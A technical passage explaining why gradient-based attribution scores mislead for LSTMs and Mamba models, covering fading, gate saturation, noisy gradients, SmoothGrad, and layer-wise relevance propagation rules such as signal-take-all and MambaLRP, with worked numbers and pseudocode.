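Gradient scores for a recurrent model can be hard to interpret even when the software computes every derivative correctly. Early tokens often score close to zero because gradients fade as they pass back through the memory updates. A recent token that decides the output can also score close to zero, because gradients saturate where a gate is already almost fully open or closed. Two almost identical inputs can get quite different scores because gradients become noisy where a small change of input alters the derivatives sharply.

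### Fading

The derivative of the output with respect to the memory at token $i$ contains one retention factor for every later token. If each factor is 0.9, the signal halves about every 7 tokens, and $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ of it is left after 50 tokens. If each is 0.99, the signal halves about every 69 tokens, and $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ of it is left. A small difference in the gates can therefore determine whether a word from two sentences back gets a visible score.

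In an LSTM, the retention factor along the cell state is the forget gate. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this to explain why an LSTM's gradients often highlight only the last few steps of a sequence. Their approximation for one step also multiplies by the output gate and the slope of tanh. This overstates the fading, because a value that stays in the cell state passes through the output gate and tanh only once, when the layer reads it out. If the forget gate stays at 1, the gradient does not fade along the cell state, and Arras and colleagues point out that every input to the cell then gets the same error signal.

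The unrolled scan showed that fading in Mamba depends on the sum of the later tokens' step sizes. With the decay constant $a$ at −1, 50 tokens with a step of 0.105 each reduce the signal to 0.005 of its original size. The reduction is the same if 49 of the tokens have a step of 0.001 and the other has a step of 5.2. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) concludes that Mamba can preserve a distant token only across a long "corridor" of steps close to zero.

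The state path can shrink the signal but not amplify it, because the step sizes are positive and $a$ is negative, so every factor lies strictly between 0 and 1. Gated DeltaNet cannot amplify stored content either, as long as its keys have length 1 and both gates lie between 0 and 1. An ordinary recurrent network can amplify the signal, because its factors contain weight matrices whose product can grow exponentially.

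*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves the corresponding result for Mamba and Mamba-2. The largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which a small change in the state grows per step, is never positive. Piaseczny and colleagues prove a bound on the training gradients of a multi-layer selective model that holds under a stability condition and does not depend on text length. The bound contains factors of the form $1/(1-\rho)$, so it loosens as the retention limit $\rho$ approaches 1. The read coefficients and the layers above can still enlarge a gradient, but this enlargement doesn't compound with each token along the state path.

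How strongly this favours recent tokens is less settled. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that the derivative of one layer's output at token $t$ with respect to its input at token $s$ satisfies

$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| = O\!\left(e^{-\kappa (t-s)}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is proportional to $\ln(1/A_{\max})$ and $A_{\max}$ is the largest retention factor in the layer. They also plotted the logarithm of this derivative against distance for Mamba models of several sizes. It fell roughly along a straight line, both at initialization and during training, as exponential decay predicts.

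The theorem gives only an upper limit, though. With $A_{\max}=0.9999$, the limit takes almost 7,000 tokens to halve. Horbatko states that exponential fading also requires the average step size to stay above some positive value over every relevant stretch of text. In *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) show that a selective layer can counteract memory decay dynamically. Their result describes what the layer can do, so it is compatible with measurements of what trained models do on average.

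In hybrid models, gradients can also flow through attention layers, which connect distant tokens in a single step. This route avoids the long product, but the gradient can still be small because, as Horbatko notes, when attention is spread over many competing tokens, each gets a weight of roughly one divided by their number.

### Saturation

Saturation can affect a token at any distance. Suppose that a layer outputs $\sigma(10k-5)\,v$, where $v$ is a stored value and $k$ is a feature of the current token that controls the gate. At $k=1$, the gate is at 0.993 and almost all of $v$ passes. The Gradient × Input score of $k$ is

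$$k\cdot 10\,\sigma'(5)\,v = 0.066\,v .$$

Setting $k$ to 0 closes the gate to 0.007 and removes $0.987\,v$, about 15 times as much. The derivative is correct, since a 1% change in $k$ has almost no effect. It is small because the sigmoid is flat at 5, and it contains no information about the steep part in the middle.

Gradient × Input can also overstate a gate's effect. At $k=0.5$, where the gate is half open and the slope is greatest, it gives $k$ a score of $1.25\,v$, although setting $k$ to 0 removes only $0.493\,v$. Multiplying all gate scores by a constant would therefore not correct them.

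*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats this as a failure of "agreement", its term for the requirement that attribution scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within some tolerance. One remedy is to average gradients along a path from a reference input, as Integrated Gradients does.

LSTM gates are especially prone to saturation because long memory requires it. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, derive the gradient that reaches a gate in LSTMs and in gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative. The gradient is multiplied by $z(1-z)$ as it passes back from a gate's value $z$ to its sigmoid's input. This factor is 0.25 for a half-open gate, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0099 at 0.99. A forget gate at 0.9 loses nearly all stored content within 50 tokens. The content survives at 0.99, but the gradient then gives very little credit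 to the tokens that keep the gate open.

The same trade-off appears in training. According to *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), gates learn slowly at first because the gradient fades through the recurrence, and then, once they begin to retain information for longer, because they saturate.

The tanh that an LSTM applies to its cell state has a similar effect on content. If a cell state has accumulated to 3, the output before the gate is 0.995 and the slope of tanh is 0.0099. The scores of all the tokens that contributed to this value then sum to only $3\times 0.0099 = 0.03$. Recent and old contributions shrink by the same factor, so their ranking within the cell is unchanged, but the cell loses weight relative to cells that hold smaller values.

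Mamba's step size involves two functions that flatten at opposite ends. Softplus is flat for very negative inputs, where the step is close to zero and the layer keeps its memory. The exponential that turns the step into a retention factor is flat for large steps, where the layer has already erased nearly everything. For $a=-1$ the combination is exactly $1-\sigma(z)$, so the earlier numbers carry over. For example, if a full stop has a feature $k=1$ that sets $z=10k-5$, the layer keeps 0.7% of the old memory $h$, whereas it would keep 99.3% without that feature. Gradient × Input scores this forgetting effect at $-0.066\,h$ instead of $-0.987\,h$. The erased words also score close to zero, so the scores hardly show that the layer erased anything.

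Writing to memory does not saturate in the same way. In the common simplified version of Mamba that Wang and colleagues use, the layer multiplies new content by the step size itself, so the amount written keeps growing with the step size. A token that replaces old memory with its own content can therefore get a large direct-path score for writing and almost none for erasing.

### Forgotten tokens and missed tokens

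On the direct path of a selective scan, the product of retention factors that shrinks the gradient also shrinks the token's content on the forward pass. If only 0.5% of a token's contribution is left in memory, its score should be small. So although papers on attribution often describe fading as a fault of the method, that description is mistaken for the direct path.

A missed token is one that still matters to the output although its derivative is close to zero, like the full stop in the previous example. Gradients can also miss a token that a recurrent network with a nonlinear state update has stored. An example is a network with a single state, $h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1})$. The state settles at 0.9575 if it starts from 0.5 and at −0.9575 if it starts from −0.5, so it keeps the sign of its initial value indefinitely. But each update near these values multiplies the derivative with respect to the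 initial value by 0.17, so after 50 steps the derivative is below $10^{-37}$.

An LSTM can latch a value like this because its output feeds back into its gates and new content. This may help explain why, in synthetic tests by Ismail and colleagues, an LSTM's gradients did not highlight features in the middle of the sequences, even though it used them to classify 98.6% of the sequences correctly. A Mamba scan cannot latch a value through its state alone, because its update is linear in the state for given tokens, so a faded gradient is better evidence of forgetting in Mamba than in an LSTM. Even in Mamba, it is evidence only about the direct path through one layer, because the token's information may have moved to another position or the token may have opened a saturated gate in a later layer.

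Some trained models do forget early parts of their input. Wang and colleagues placed a statement at different points in long documents and asked Mamba-Codestral-7B, a language model built on Mamba, to retrieve it. Its accuracy was lower when the statement was near the beginning, while the transformer Mistral-7B performed about equally well at every position.

A more controlled test fed images to the models as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Noise in the first 32 pixels lowered the Mamba model's accuracy from 67.4% to 65.8%, and noise in the last 32 lowered it to 12.6%. The early pixels contained usable information, since noise there reduced a transformer's accuracy from 58.0% to 44.7%. A low attribution score for the early pixels would have accurately described this Mamba model, though the test does not measure how much a language model forgets in ordinary text.

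What a model forgets also depends on its training. Fan and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs to identify which pair of symbols a sequence contained and whether its first and last tokens were equal. When the two tokens were far apart in every training example, accuracy on long sequences fell to about 50%, the level a model can reach by reading one of the tokens and guessing. When 20% of the training examples had both tokens within the last ten positions, accuracy on the same long-gap test rose to about 90% or more. A near-zero attribution score for the first token would be plausible for a model that had failed to learn the task, but wrong for a model with the same architecture that had learned it.

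Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, give one theoretical condition under which forgetting is permanent. They assign an energy to the hidden state and assume that one energy function guarantees stability for every possible sequence of gate values. Under this assumption, once a direction in the memory has no energy, no later token can make it readable again, which they call irreversible forgetting. They stress that trained Mamba models need not satisfy the assumption, and that their test of the scan does not certify a full network with normalization and residual connections.

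The most direct way to check whether a gradient method has missed a token's influence is to replace the token with several plausible alternatives and rerun the model. If the output changes substantially, the method missed it. If the output never changes, the model probably didn't retain the token's information, didn't use it, or got the same information from elsewhere in the text.

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) studies what Mamba's hidden state loses. It uses auto-encoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct their input from a compressed form, rather than gradients or edits. Successfully reconstructing a token shows that the hidden state still contains it, but not that the model uses it for a given prediction.

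### Noise

A gradient is noisy if it varies strongly between inputs that produce almost the same output. For example, the function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, yet its slope swings between −9 and 11. Over any noticeable change in $x$, the average slope is about 1, but the derivative at a single point mostly reflects the sine term.

Deep networks can develop such ripples. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained ReLU networks, in which each unit is either on or off. The gradient is a sum over all routes through the network whose units are all on. In a typical case, half the units in a layer are on for one input, and half of those are also on for another. The share of common routes therefore halves with each layer, and the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs falls as $1/2^L$ with depth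 $L$. In a 24-layer network, the gradients at neighbouring inputs looked like white noise.

Skip connections weaken this effect considerably. For residual networks with batch normalization, Balduzzi and colleagues derive a correlation that falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, up to a constant. This architecture is closer to Mamba, which has skip connections around every block, but their theorem doesn't cover smooth activations such as SiLU or a selective scan. It also applies only at initialization, and they expect shattering to decrease during training.

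Recurrent models are also sensitive because their retention factors multiply, so small changes in many gates compound. Raising 50 factors from 0.90 to 0.91 increases their product by 74%, from 0.0052 to 0.0090. Part of this increase is a true change in what the memory retains, so not every jump in the gradient is an error.

Cancellation magnifies such changes. In the two-token example from the previous section, the derivative for the second token was the difference between a direct-path term of 0.731 and a gate-path term of 0.576. If the gate term grows by 10%, the total falls by 37%, from 0.155 to 0.097. Normalization layers make cancellation common because the Gradient × Input scores across such a layer sum to zero. These layers also divide the gradient by the size of the incoming vector, so the gradient changes quickly where that vector is small.

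The stability results for Mamba do not rule out noisy gradients. Halloran and colleagues show that small changes in the state do not grow exponentially, but the ripple function's output changes are equally small. They also ran Mamba models and comparable Pythia transformers at two reduced numerical precisions. Benchmark accuracy shifted by 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points on average for Mamba, and by 0.13 and 0.41 for Pythia. This is good evidence that both models' outputs are about equally robust to rounding, but it does not show how smooth their derivatives are.

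### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging as a remedy for noisy gradients. They worked with image classifiers and found that a pixel's derivatives could change markedly between two pictures that look identical to a person. Applied to a language model, their method has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of samples $n$.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise to every dimension of every token embedding.
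3. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient of the chosen output.
4. Repeat with new noise until there are $n$ gradients, and average them.

As a formula, with $e$ for all the embeddings together,

$$\hat g(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla F(e+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Multiplying the average by the original embeddings and summing over dimensions then gives signed token scores. For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They judged the results by eye. With 50 samples, the method takes 50 forward and backward passes instead of one. The sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, according to a result cited in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025), so halving it takes four times as many samples.

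*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies the average gradient as an estimate of the exact gradient of a different function, the model's output averaged over Gaussian noise around the input. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients instead, so the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For the ripple function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is enough to remove the ripple and recover a slope of 1.

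Averaging over noise does little to counter fading. If the noise gives the exponent in Mamba's retention product a standard deviation of 0.5, the average product rises only from 0.0052 to 0.0058. If the model has forgotten the token, the gradient should stay small.

Averaging scores over noisy samples reduces saturation only if the noise reaches the steep part of the curve. In the gate example at $k=1$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the score of $k$ from $0.066\,v$ to $0.105\,v$, and a standard deviation of 0.2 raises it to $0.25\,v$. Both are far below the $0.987\,v$ that the output loses when $k$ is set to 0. Larger noise would reach more of the curve but would also blur together inputs that the model correctly treats as different. Averaging also doesn't correct systematic errors, such as the doubling of scores at Mamba's output gate, because the same doubling occurs in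 every noisy sample.

The variation may also be real. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that scattered pixels might be central to a classifier's decision, in which case a smoother map would look better but describe the model less accurately. In text, a model may depend on a sharp distinction between two similar embeddings, which smoothing would weaken.

The noisy inputs also cause problems. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that SmoothGrad samples some images outside the valid range of pixel values, which adds noise of its own, up to about 12.6% in one experiment. In a language model, the valid input vectors are a finite set of embeddings, so practically every noisy sample corresponds to no text. Unless training included similar noise, the averaged gradient partly describes how the model behaves on inputs it never encounters in use.

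## Relevance propagation rules for gates and memory

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works with the output score instead of its derivative. It divides the score among the units of the last layer, divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and continues down to the token embeddings. Every kind of layer needs a rule for this division. The rule is obvious for linear layers but not for the product of a gate and a signal, where the choice of rule largely determines which tokens get credit in a recurrent model.

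### Dividing a score backwards

A unit's share of the score is its relevance. LRP sets the relevance of the chosen output to $F$ and that of all other outputs to zero. Each unit $j$ then passes a message $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ to every unit $i$ below it, subject to two conditions:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

Each unit thus passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives. Arras and colleagues, in their chapter on LSTMs, compare this to Kirchhoff's current law, under which the current into a junction equals the current out of it. If every layer conserves relevance in this way, the token scores add up to $F$.

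In a linear layer, $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input adds a known amount to the output, so LRP divides the relevance in proportion to these amounts. The usual version is the epsilon rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit, the bias adds 0.5, and the unit's relevance equals its value of 2.5. With $\epsilon = 0$, the inputs receive relevance of 3 and −1, and the bias receives the remaining 0.5.

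The stabilizer $\epsilon$, a small positive number, matters when contributions nearly cancel. If the inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, the unit's value is only 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into shares of 30 and −29. Setting $\epsilon = 0.1$ halves them to 15 and −14.5. These add up to 0.5, so the stabilizer has absorbed the other half of the relevance. A large $\epsilon$ removes detail and keeps the strongest contributions.

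Biases also absorb relevance. A bias can be treated as an extra input that always equals 1, so it receives a share of the relevance, but it has no lower layer to pass that share to. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, include an option to spread the bias's share equally over the layer's real inputs. This restores the exact total but also gives some relevance to inputs whose value is zero. They leave the option off by default.

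Kakati and Puhan write the resulting shortfall as a sum over layers,

$$F - \sum_i R_i = \sum_\ell D_\ell ,$$

where $D_\ell$ is what the constants in layer $\ell$ absorb. Besides ordinary biases, these include the constant shifts that some normalization layers add. A correct LRP implementation can therefore miss the output by a wide margin in a model with many such constants. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest a cleaner check: set all biases to zero and see whether the scores then sum to the logit.

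### When LRP equals Gradient × Input

The epsilon rule looks unlike a gradient, but without the stabilizer it gives the same result as Gradient × Input in a linear layer. Suppose that the relevance of each output unit is its Gradient × Input score, $R_j = \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}z_j$. The chain rule then gives

$$a_i\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i} = a_i\sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j ,$$

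which is the epsilon rule with $\epsilon=0$.

Any difference must therefore come from the nonlinear steps. At an activation function $a = f(z)$, LRP normally uses the identity rule, which passes the relevance through unchanged. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that LRP is then the same as backpropagation with the ratio $f(z)/z$ in place of the slope $f'(z)$. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The two are equal only for functions that are straight lines through zero, possibly with different slopes on either side.

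LRP and Gradient × Input give identical scores in a network of linear layers and ReLU-type activations if no units are multiplied together and LRP uses no stabilizer. Biases do not change this, because both methods leave the same share of the output out of the input scores.

Adding a stabilizer $\epsilon$ makes the scores differ from Gradient × Input. In a ReLU network, it replaces the slope of 1 for an active unit with $z/(z+\epsilon)$, so a unit with $z=\epsilon$ passes on only half as much. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as an attenuated step function and notes that Gradient × Input, which has no stabilizer, is noisy in deep networks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used a fairly large value, $\epsilon=0.1$, in a ReLU network, and the scores were smoother but still resembled Gradient × Input.

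LSTMs and Mamba models don't meet the conditions for equality because their activations are smooth and they multiply signals together. For tanh, the difference is an advantage because LRP's identity rule removes the form of saturation described in the previous section. For the saturated cell state of 3, LRP uses the ratio $\tanh(3)/3 = 0.332$ in place of the slope, so it distributes the full output of 0.995 among the tokens instead of the 0.03 that the slope would give.

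The sigmoid and softplus functions cause problems for relevance propagation because they are nonzero at zero. At $z=0.01$, the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ is about 50, and it grows without limit as $z$ approaches 0. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP no longer produced meaningful scores in networks with these activations, and they suspect that this ratio caused the scores to concentrate on a few inputs. LSTM gates use the sigmoid and Mamba's step size uses softplus, so any relevance sent through them can become inflated on its way to the tokens. This is a practical reason not to send relevance through these gates.

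Products break the equality more simply, by doubling scores as already described. Ancona and colleagues excluded products from their proof for this reason, but still used ordinary backpropagation through the gates in their LSTM experiments. In their 2019 comparison of methods for recurrent networks, Arras and colleagues object that this violates conservation and conclude that the LSTM results are weak evidence about LRP.

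### Four rules for a gate and its signal

Let $g$ be an LSTM gate, $s$ the signal it multiplies, and $R_p$ the relevance of their product. The 2019 comparison describes four ways to divide $R_p$ between $g$ and $s$. The two columns on the right show the results for a gate of 0.5 with a signal of 3 and then −0.6, taking the value of the product as its relevance.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | $s=3$, $R_p=1.5$: gate, signal | $s=-0.6$, $R_p=-0.3$: gate, signal |
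|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0, 1.5 | 0, −0.3 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R_p$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R_p$ | 0.214, 1.286 | 1.5, −1.8 |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R_p$ | 0.214, 1.286 | −0.136, −0.164 |
| Half | $\frac12 R_p$ | $\frac12 R_p$ | 0.75, 0.75 | −0.15, −0.15 |

Every row conserves the total, so conservation cannot decide between them.

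In 2017, Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed signal-take-all, which assigns all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Their intuition is that the gate's value already affects the signal's relevance through the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product contributes little to the next layer and receives little relevance to pass back to the signal.

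The proportional rule appeared in work on machine translation and in *RUDDER* (2018), a reinforcement learning method that uses an LSTM to spread a delayed reward over earlier steps. It follows the epsilon rule but is less justified, because $g$ and $s$ are multiplied, not added. When they have opposite signs and similar sizes, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become large, as in the last column. In their chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues needed a stabilizer of 0.2 to keep this rule numerically stable, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

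Taking absolute values avoids the instability but still compares quantities on different scales. For example, doubling a signal and halving the weights applied to its product with the gate leaves the model's output unchanged but increases the signal's share of the relevance.

The half rule, also from RUDDER, does not have this problem. It assigns each factor half the relevance that Gradient × Input does, so it corrects the doubling without changing the balance between the factors. However, the relevance sent into a gate still has to pass through the gate's sigmoid and the linear layer below, which can inflate it.

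### The Taylor argument for signal-take-all

Arras and colleagues support signal-take-all with a more formal argument from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that derives LRP rules from Taylor expansions. The framework treats a unit's relevance as a function of the values below it and expands that function around a point where it is zero. Each first-order term is then the part of the relevance due to one input.

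Let $u$ and $v$ be the values that enter the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh. Near the actual input, they model the relevance of the product as

$$\hat R(u,v) = c\,\sigma(u)\tanh(v),$$

with a constant $c$ that makes the model match the actual relevance. Expanding around a root $(\tilde u,\tilde v)$, a point where $\hat R$ is zero, gives

$$\hat R(u,v) \approx \underbrace{c\,\sigma'(\tilde u)\tanh(\tilde v)(u-\tilde u)}_{\text{gate}} + \underbrace{c\,\sigma(\tilde u)\tanh'(\tilde v)(v-\tilde v)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

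The sigmoid never reaches zero, so every root has $\tilde v = 0$. The gate's term has a factor of $\tanh(0)$, which makes it zero at every root. At the nearest root, where $\tilde u = u$, the signal's term is $c\,\sigma(u)\,v$.

This term only approximates the relevance because the expansion ignores the flattening of tanh. It is 8% too large at $v=0.5$ and about twice the correct value at $v=2$. Signal-take-all instead assigns the exact relevance to the signal. The expansion is exact with a ReLU or no activation in place of tanh. This includes the forget gate, which multiplies the old cell state directly.

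The argument depends on what counts as no contribution. At $u=-5$ the gate's value is 0.007 and hardly anything passes, but this is not a root because the product is not exactly zero. Someone who regards a closed gate as the neutral state could still credit the gate with nearly the whole product. The expansion formalizes the intuition that gates regulate and signals carry information, but does not prove it.

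The expansion argument also applies only partly to Mamba. The retention factor $A_t=\exp(\Delta_t A)$ is never zero, so the same reasoning gives all the relevance of $A_t h_{t-1}$ to the memory $h_{t-1}$. This reasoning does not extend to the write and read vectors, which come from linear projections and can be zero. For a product of two unrestricted numbers such as 0.5 and 3, the nearest root sets the smaller one to zero, and the expansion would give all the relevance to the 0.5. The justification in Mamba therefore depends more on conservation.

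### Relevance fades along the forget gates

The rules for sums and products are enough to follow relevance back through an LSTM's memory. One memory cell updates as $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t z_t$. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of $c_t$ between the two terms, and signal-take-all passes each part to $c_{t-1}$ and $z_t$ without giving any to the gates. Repeating this from the last token $T$ back to token $k$ yields

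$$R(z_k) = \frac{R(c_T)}{c_T}\left(\prod_{t=k+1}^{T} f_t\right) i_k z_k .$$

The first factor is the same for all tokens, and the last, $i_k z_k$, is what token $k$ wrote to the cell state. The middle factor is the product of all later forget gates, which also shrinks the gradient along the cell state. LRP therefore removes the effect of tanh saturation, but the forget gates still shrink the relevance of earlier tokens.

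As with gradients, a small score is correct for content that has faded from the cell. It can be misleading when a later token erased the content by closing the forget gate, because the earlier token gets little relevance and signal-take-all gives the later token none for closing the gate.

The formula assumes that new content $z_t$ depends only on the current token. In a standard LSTM it also depends on the previous output $y_{t-1}$, so part of the relevance of $z_t$ goes back through that output to earlier cell states. This route bypasses the forget gate, so an early token can receive relevance even after the cell has lost the original value.

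The half rule makes fading much worse. At every forget gate, it assigns half of the carried memory's relevance to the gate. Even when all forget gates are fully open, the relevance passed back along the cell state halves at each token and falls below 0.1% of its starting value after ten tokens. This may be one reason the half rule does poorly in deletion tests on LSTMs but well at Mamba's output gate, which a signal passes only once per block.

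Arras and colleagues also tried changing the LSTM to suit LRP. In one of their designs, the forget gate is always 1, the new content is always positive and depends only on the current token, and the input and output gates depend only on earlier outputs. The memory is then a running sum, $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t z_t$, in which nothing fades and positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. Because this sum never decreases, they recommend negative biases in the content and input gate to stop the memory from drifting upwards. They argue that such reduced networks can often solve the same tasks. But a model that cannot forget loses much of what makes gated models useful for language, and redesigning the LSTM doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

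### The rules in MambaLRP

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derived MambaLRP from Gradient × Input, which they treat as the most basic form of LRP, by repairing each step of the Mamba block where that method fails to conserve relevance. Each repair treats some factor as a constant, written $[\,\cdot\,]_{\text{c}}$ here, in the backward pass only, so the forward pass and the model's prediction stay the same.

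Writing SiLU as $y = x\,[\sigma(x)]_{\text{c}}$ removes the excess term from the sigmoid's slope. At $x=-2$, for example, the score equals the activation's output of −0.238 and no longer has the wrong sign. This is equivalent to the identity rule, since $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)/x = \sigma(x)$.

**The selective scan.** The coefficients become constants:

$$h_t = [A_t]_{\text{c}}\,h_{t-1} + [B_t]_{\text{c}}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = [C_t]_{\text{c}}\,h_t .$$

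For a given input, the scan now behaves as if its coefficients were fixed, and the relevance of a memory entry divides between the old memory and the new content in proportion to $A_t h_{t-1}$ and $B_t x_t$. This is the LSTM signal-take-all rule applied to every product inside the scan. It is also the direct path from the earlier derivation, because relevance follows content through memory and tokens receive none for setting the coefficients.

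**The output gate.** The block multiplies the scan's output $z_A$ by the gate branch $z_B$. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the half rule here,

$$y = \tfrac12\, z_A z_B + \tfrac12\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{c}} ,$$

so that each branch receives half of the relevance. They could also have conserved the total by holding $z_B$ constant, but they prefer the half rule because it keeps the direction of the original gradient. There is another reason to treat this gate differently from an LSTM's. The gate branch ends in SiLU and not in a sigmoid, so it can output 5 or 50 and can amplify a signal. The intuition that a gate only decides how much to let through therefore fits it less well.

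The rule for normalization layers treats the size of the incoming vector as a constant. This makes the layer linear, so the scores across it no longer sum to zero. MambaLRP adopts this rule from earlier work on transformers.

For image models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also use a rule in the convolution layers that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. This rule made no noticeable difference in their language models, where they use the epsilon rule with $\epsilon=0$ in all linear and convolution layers.

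### Implementation

Arras, Puri and colleagues prove that each of these rules equals Gradient × Input on a suitably modified network. An implementation therefore needs no separate backward pass, and it needs no stabilizer because it never divides by a small $z_j$. In the pseudocode below, `const(v)` returns the value of `v` but blocks its derivative, like `.detach()` in PyTorch.

```
silu(x):
    return x * const(sigmoid(x))

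norm(x):
    return weight * x / const(size(x))

block(x):
    u = norm(x)
    a = silu(conv(W_main u))
    g = silu(W_gate u)
    A, B, C = coefficients(a)
    s = scan(const(A), const(B), const(C), a)
    p = s * g
    return x + W_out (0.5 * p + 0.5 * const(p))

F = logit of the chosen output, computed from embeddings e
G = gradient of F with respect to e
score[i] = sum over dimensions of G[i] * e[i]
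```

Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured running times comparable to plain Gradient × Input. Memory use grows with the length of the text because the software stores intermediate values for the backward pass. The modified model should produce the same logits as the original. If it does not, one of the constants has changed the forward computation.

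The repairs bring the sum of the scores much closer to the output, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to biases. The size of the gap depends on the architecture. Kakati and Puhan adapted MambaLRP to two sizes of the image model VMamba and found a median gap of 31% in the smaller model and 19% in the larger one, compared with gaps of more than 80% for plain Gradient × Input. VMamba has normalization layers with constant shifts and extra feed-forward blocks, both of which absorb relevance. The image model in the original MambaLRP experiments has neither, so its gap was probably smaller. A language model's gap depends on its own biases, so these figures do not apply to it directly.

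Current hybrid models also need rules for other layers. In Gated DeltaNet, the output is a linear function of the stored values when the decay, write strength, keys and queries are held constant. It follows algebraically that the rule for the scan also applies to this layer and that the layer conserves relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that their rules suit other models with similar components, but they tested the rules only on Mamba models.

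In the attention layers, the attention weights can be held constant, which is signal-take-all with the weights as gates. A variant, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the weights and passes it through the softmax to the keys and queries. At the softmax, AttnLRP uses plain Gradient × Input, and relevance is not conserved. Arras, Puri and colleagues describe this as a kind of bias, because a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. In a hybrid model, the choice of attention rule determines whether a token can receive relevance for directing attention to another token, much as the scan rule determines whether it can receive relevance for controlling memory.

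### The two-token example under each rule

In the two-token example, the final memory of 1.787 consists of 1.056 left over from the first token and 0.731 written by the second. With the coefficients held constant, LRP divides the relevance of 1.787 into these amounts, so its scores equal the direct-path scores. The other product rules also conserve the total but divide it differently. In the table below, relevance entering a gate is assumed to pass to the token that sets the gate. The absolute rule gives the same scores as the proportional one here because all the factors are positive.

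| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients held constant (signal-take-all) | 1.056 | 0.731 |
| Proportional or absolute rule | 0.989 | 0.799 |
| Half rule at every product | 0.528 | 1.259 |
| Fall in output when the token is set to zero | 1.056 | −0.177 |

Each of the first three rows adds up to 1.787, apart from rounding. The half rule reverses the ranking. It assigns the second token half of the 1.056 that survived from the first token, because the second token's gate let that much through. But the gate's main effect on the old memory was to erase 73.1% of it, so the rule is crediting the second token for the part that remained. Giving gates a share does not by itself make the scores reflect forgetting, and here it moves them further from the effect of removal.

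### Shares of the output and effects of removal

The last row of the table also gives a reason to object to the constant-coefficient rule. The rule assigns the second token +0.731, although removing that token raises the output. Someone who relied on the sign to increase the output would keep a token that lowers it.

The usual reply is that LRP divides a score and does not predict what happens when a token is removed. A share of 0.731 is accurate as a division of the score, because the final memory contains 0.731 that came from the second token. Ancona and colleagues argue more broadly that scores from any method that uses a backward pass are hard to relate directly to a change in the output.

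That reply is correct but rather vague about what a share means, which this example can make more precise. Setting the second token's content to zero while keeping its gate at 0.731 lowers the memory by exactly 0.731, to 1.056. The LRP score therefore predicts the effect of removing the token's content while all gates stay fixed. This intervention is easy to carry out inside the model, but no edit to the text can reproduce it, because a new token brings new gates.

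At the output gate, the half rule similarly averages two decreases in the product. The first comes from removing a token's contribution to the scan while holding the gate fixed, and the second comes from removing its contribution to the gate branch while holding the scan fixed. This interpretation holds as long as the other nonlinear factors also stay constant.

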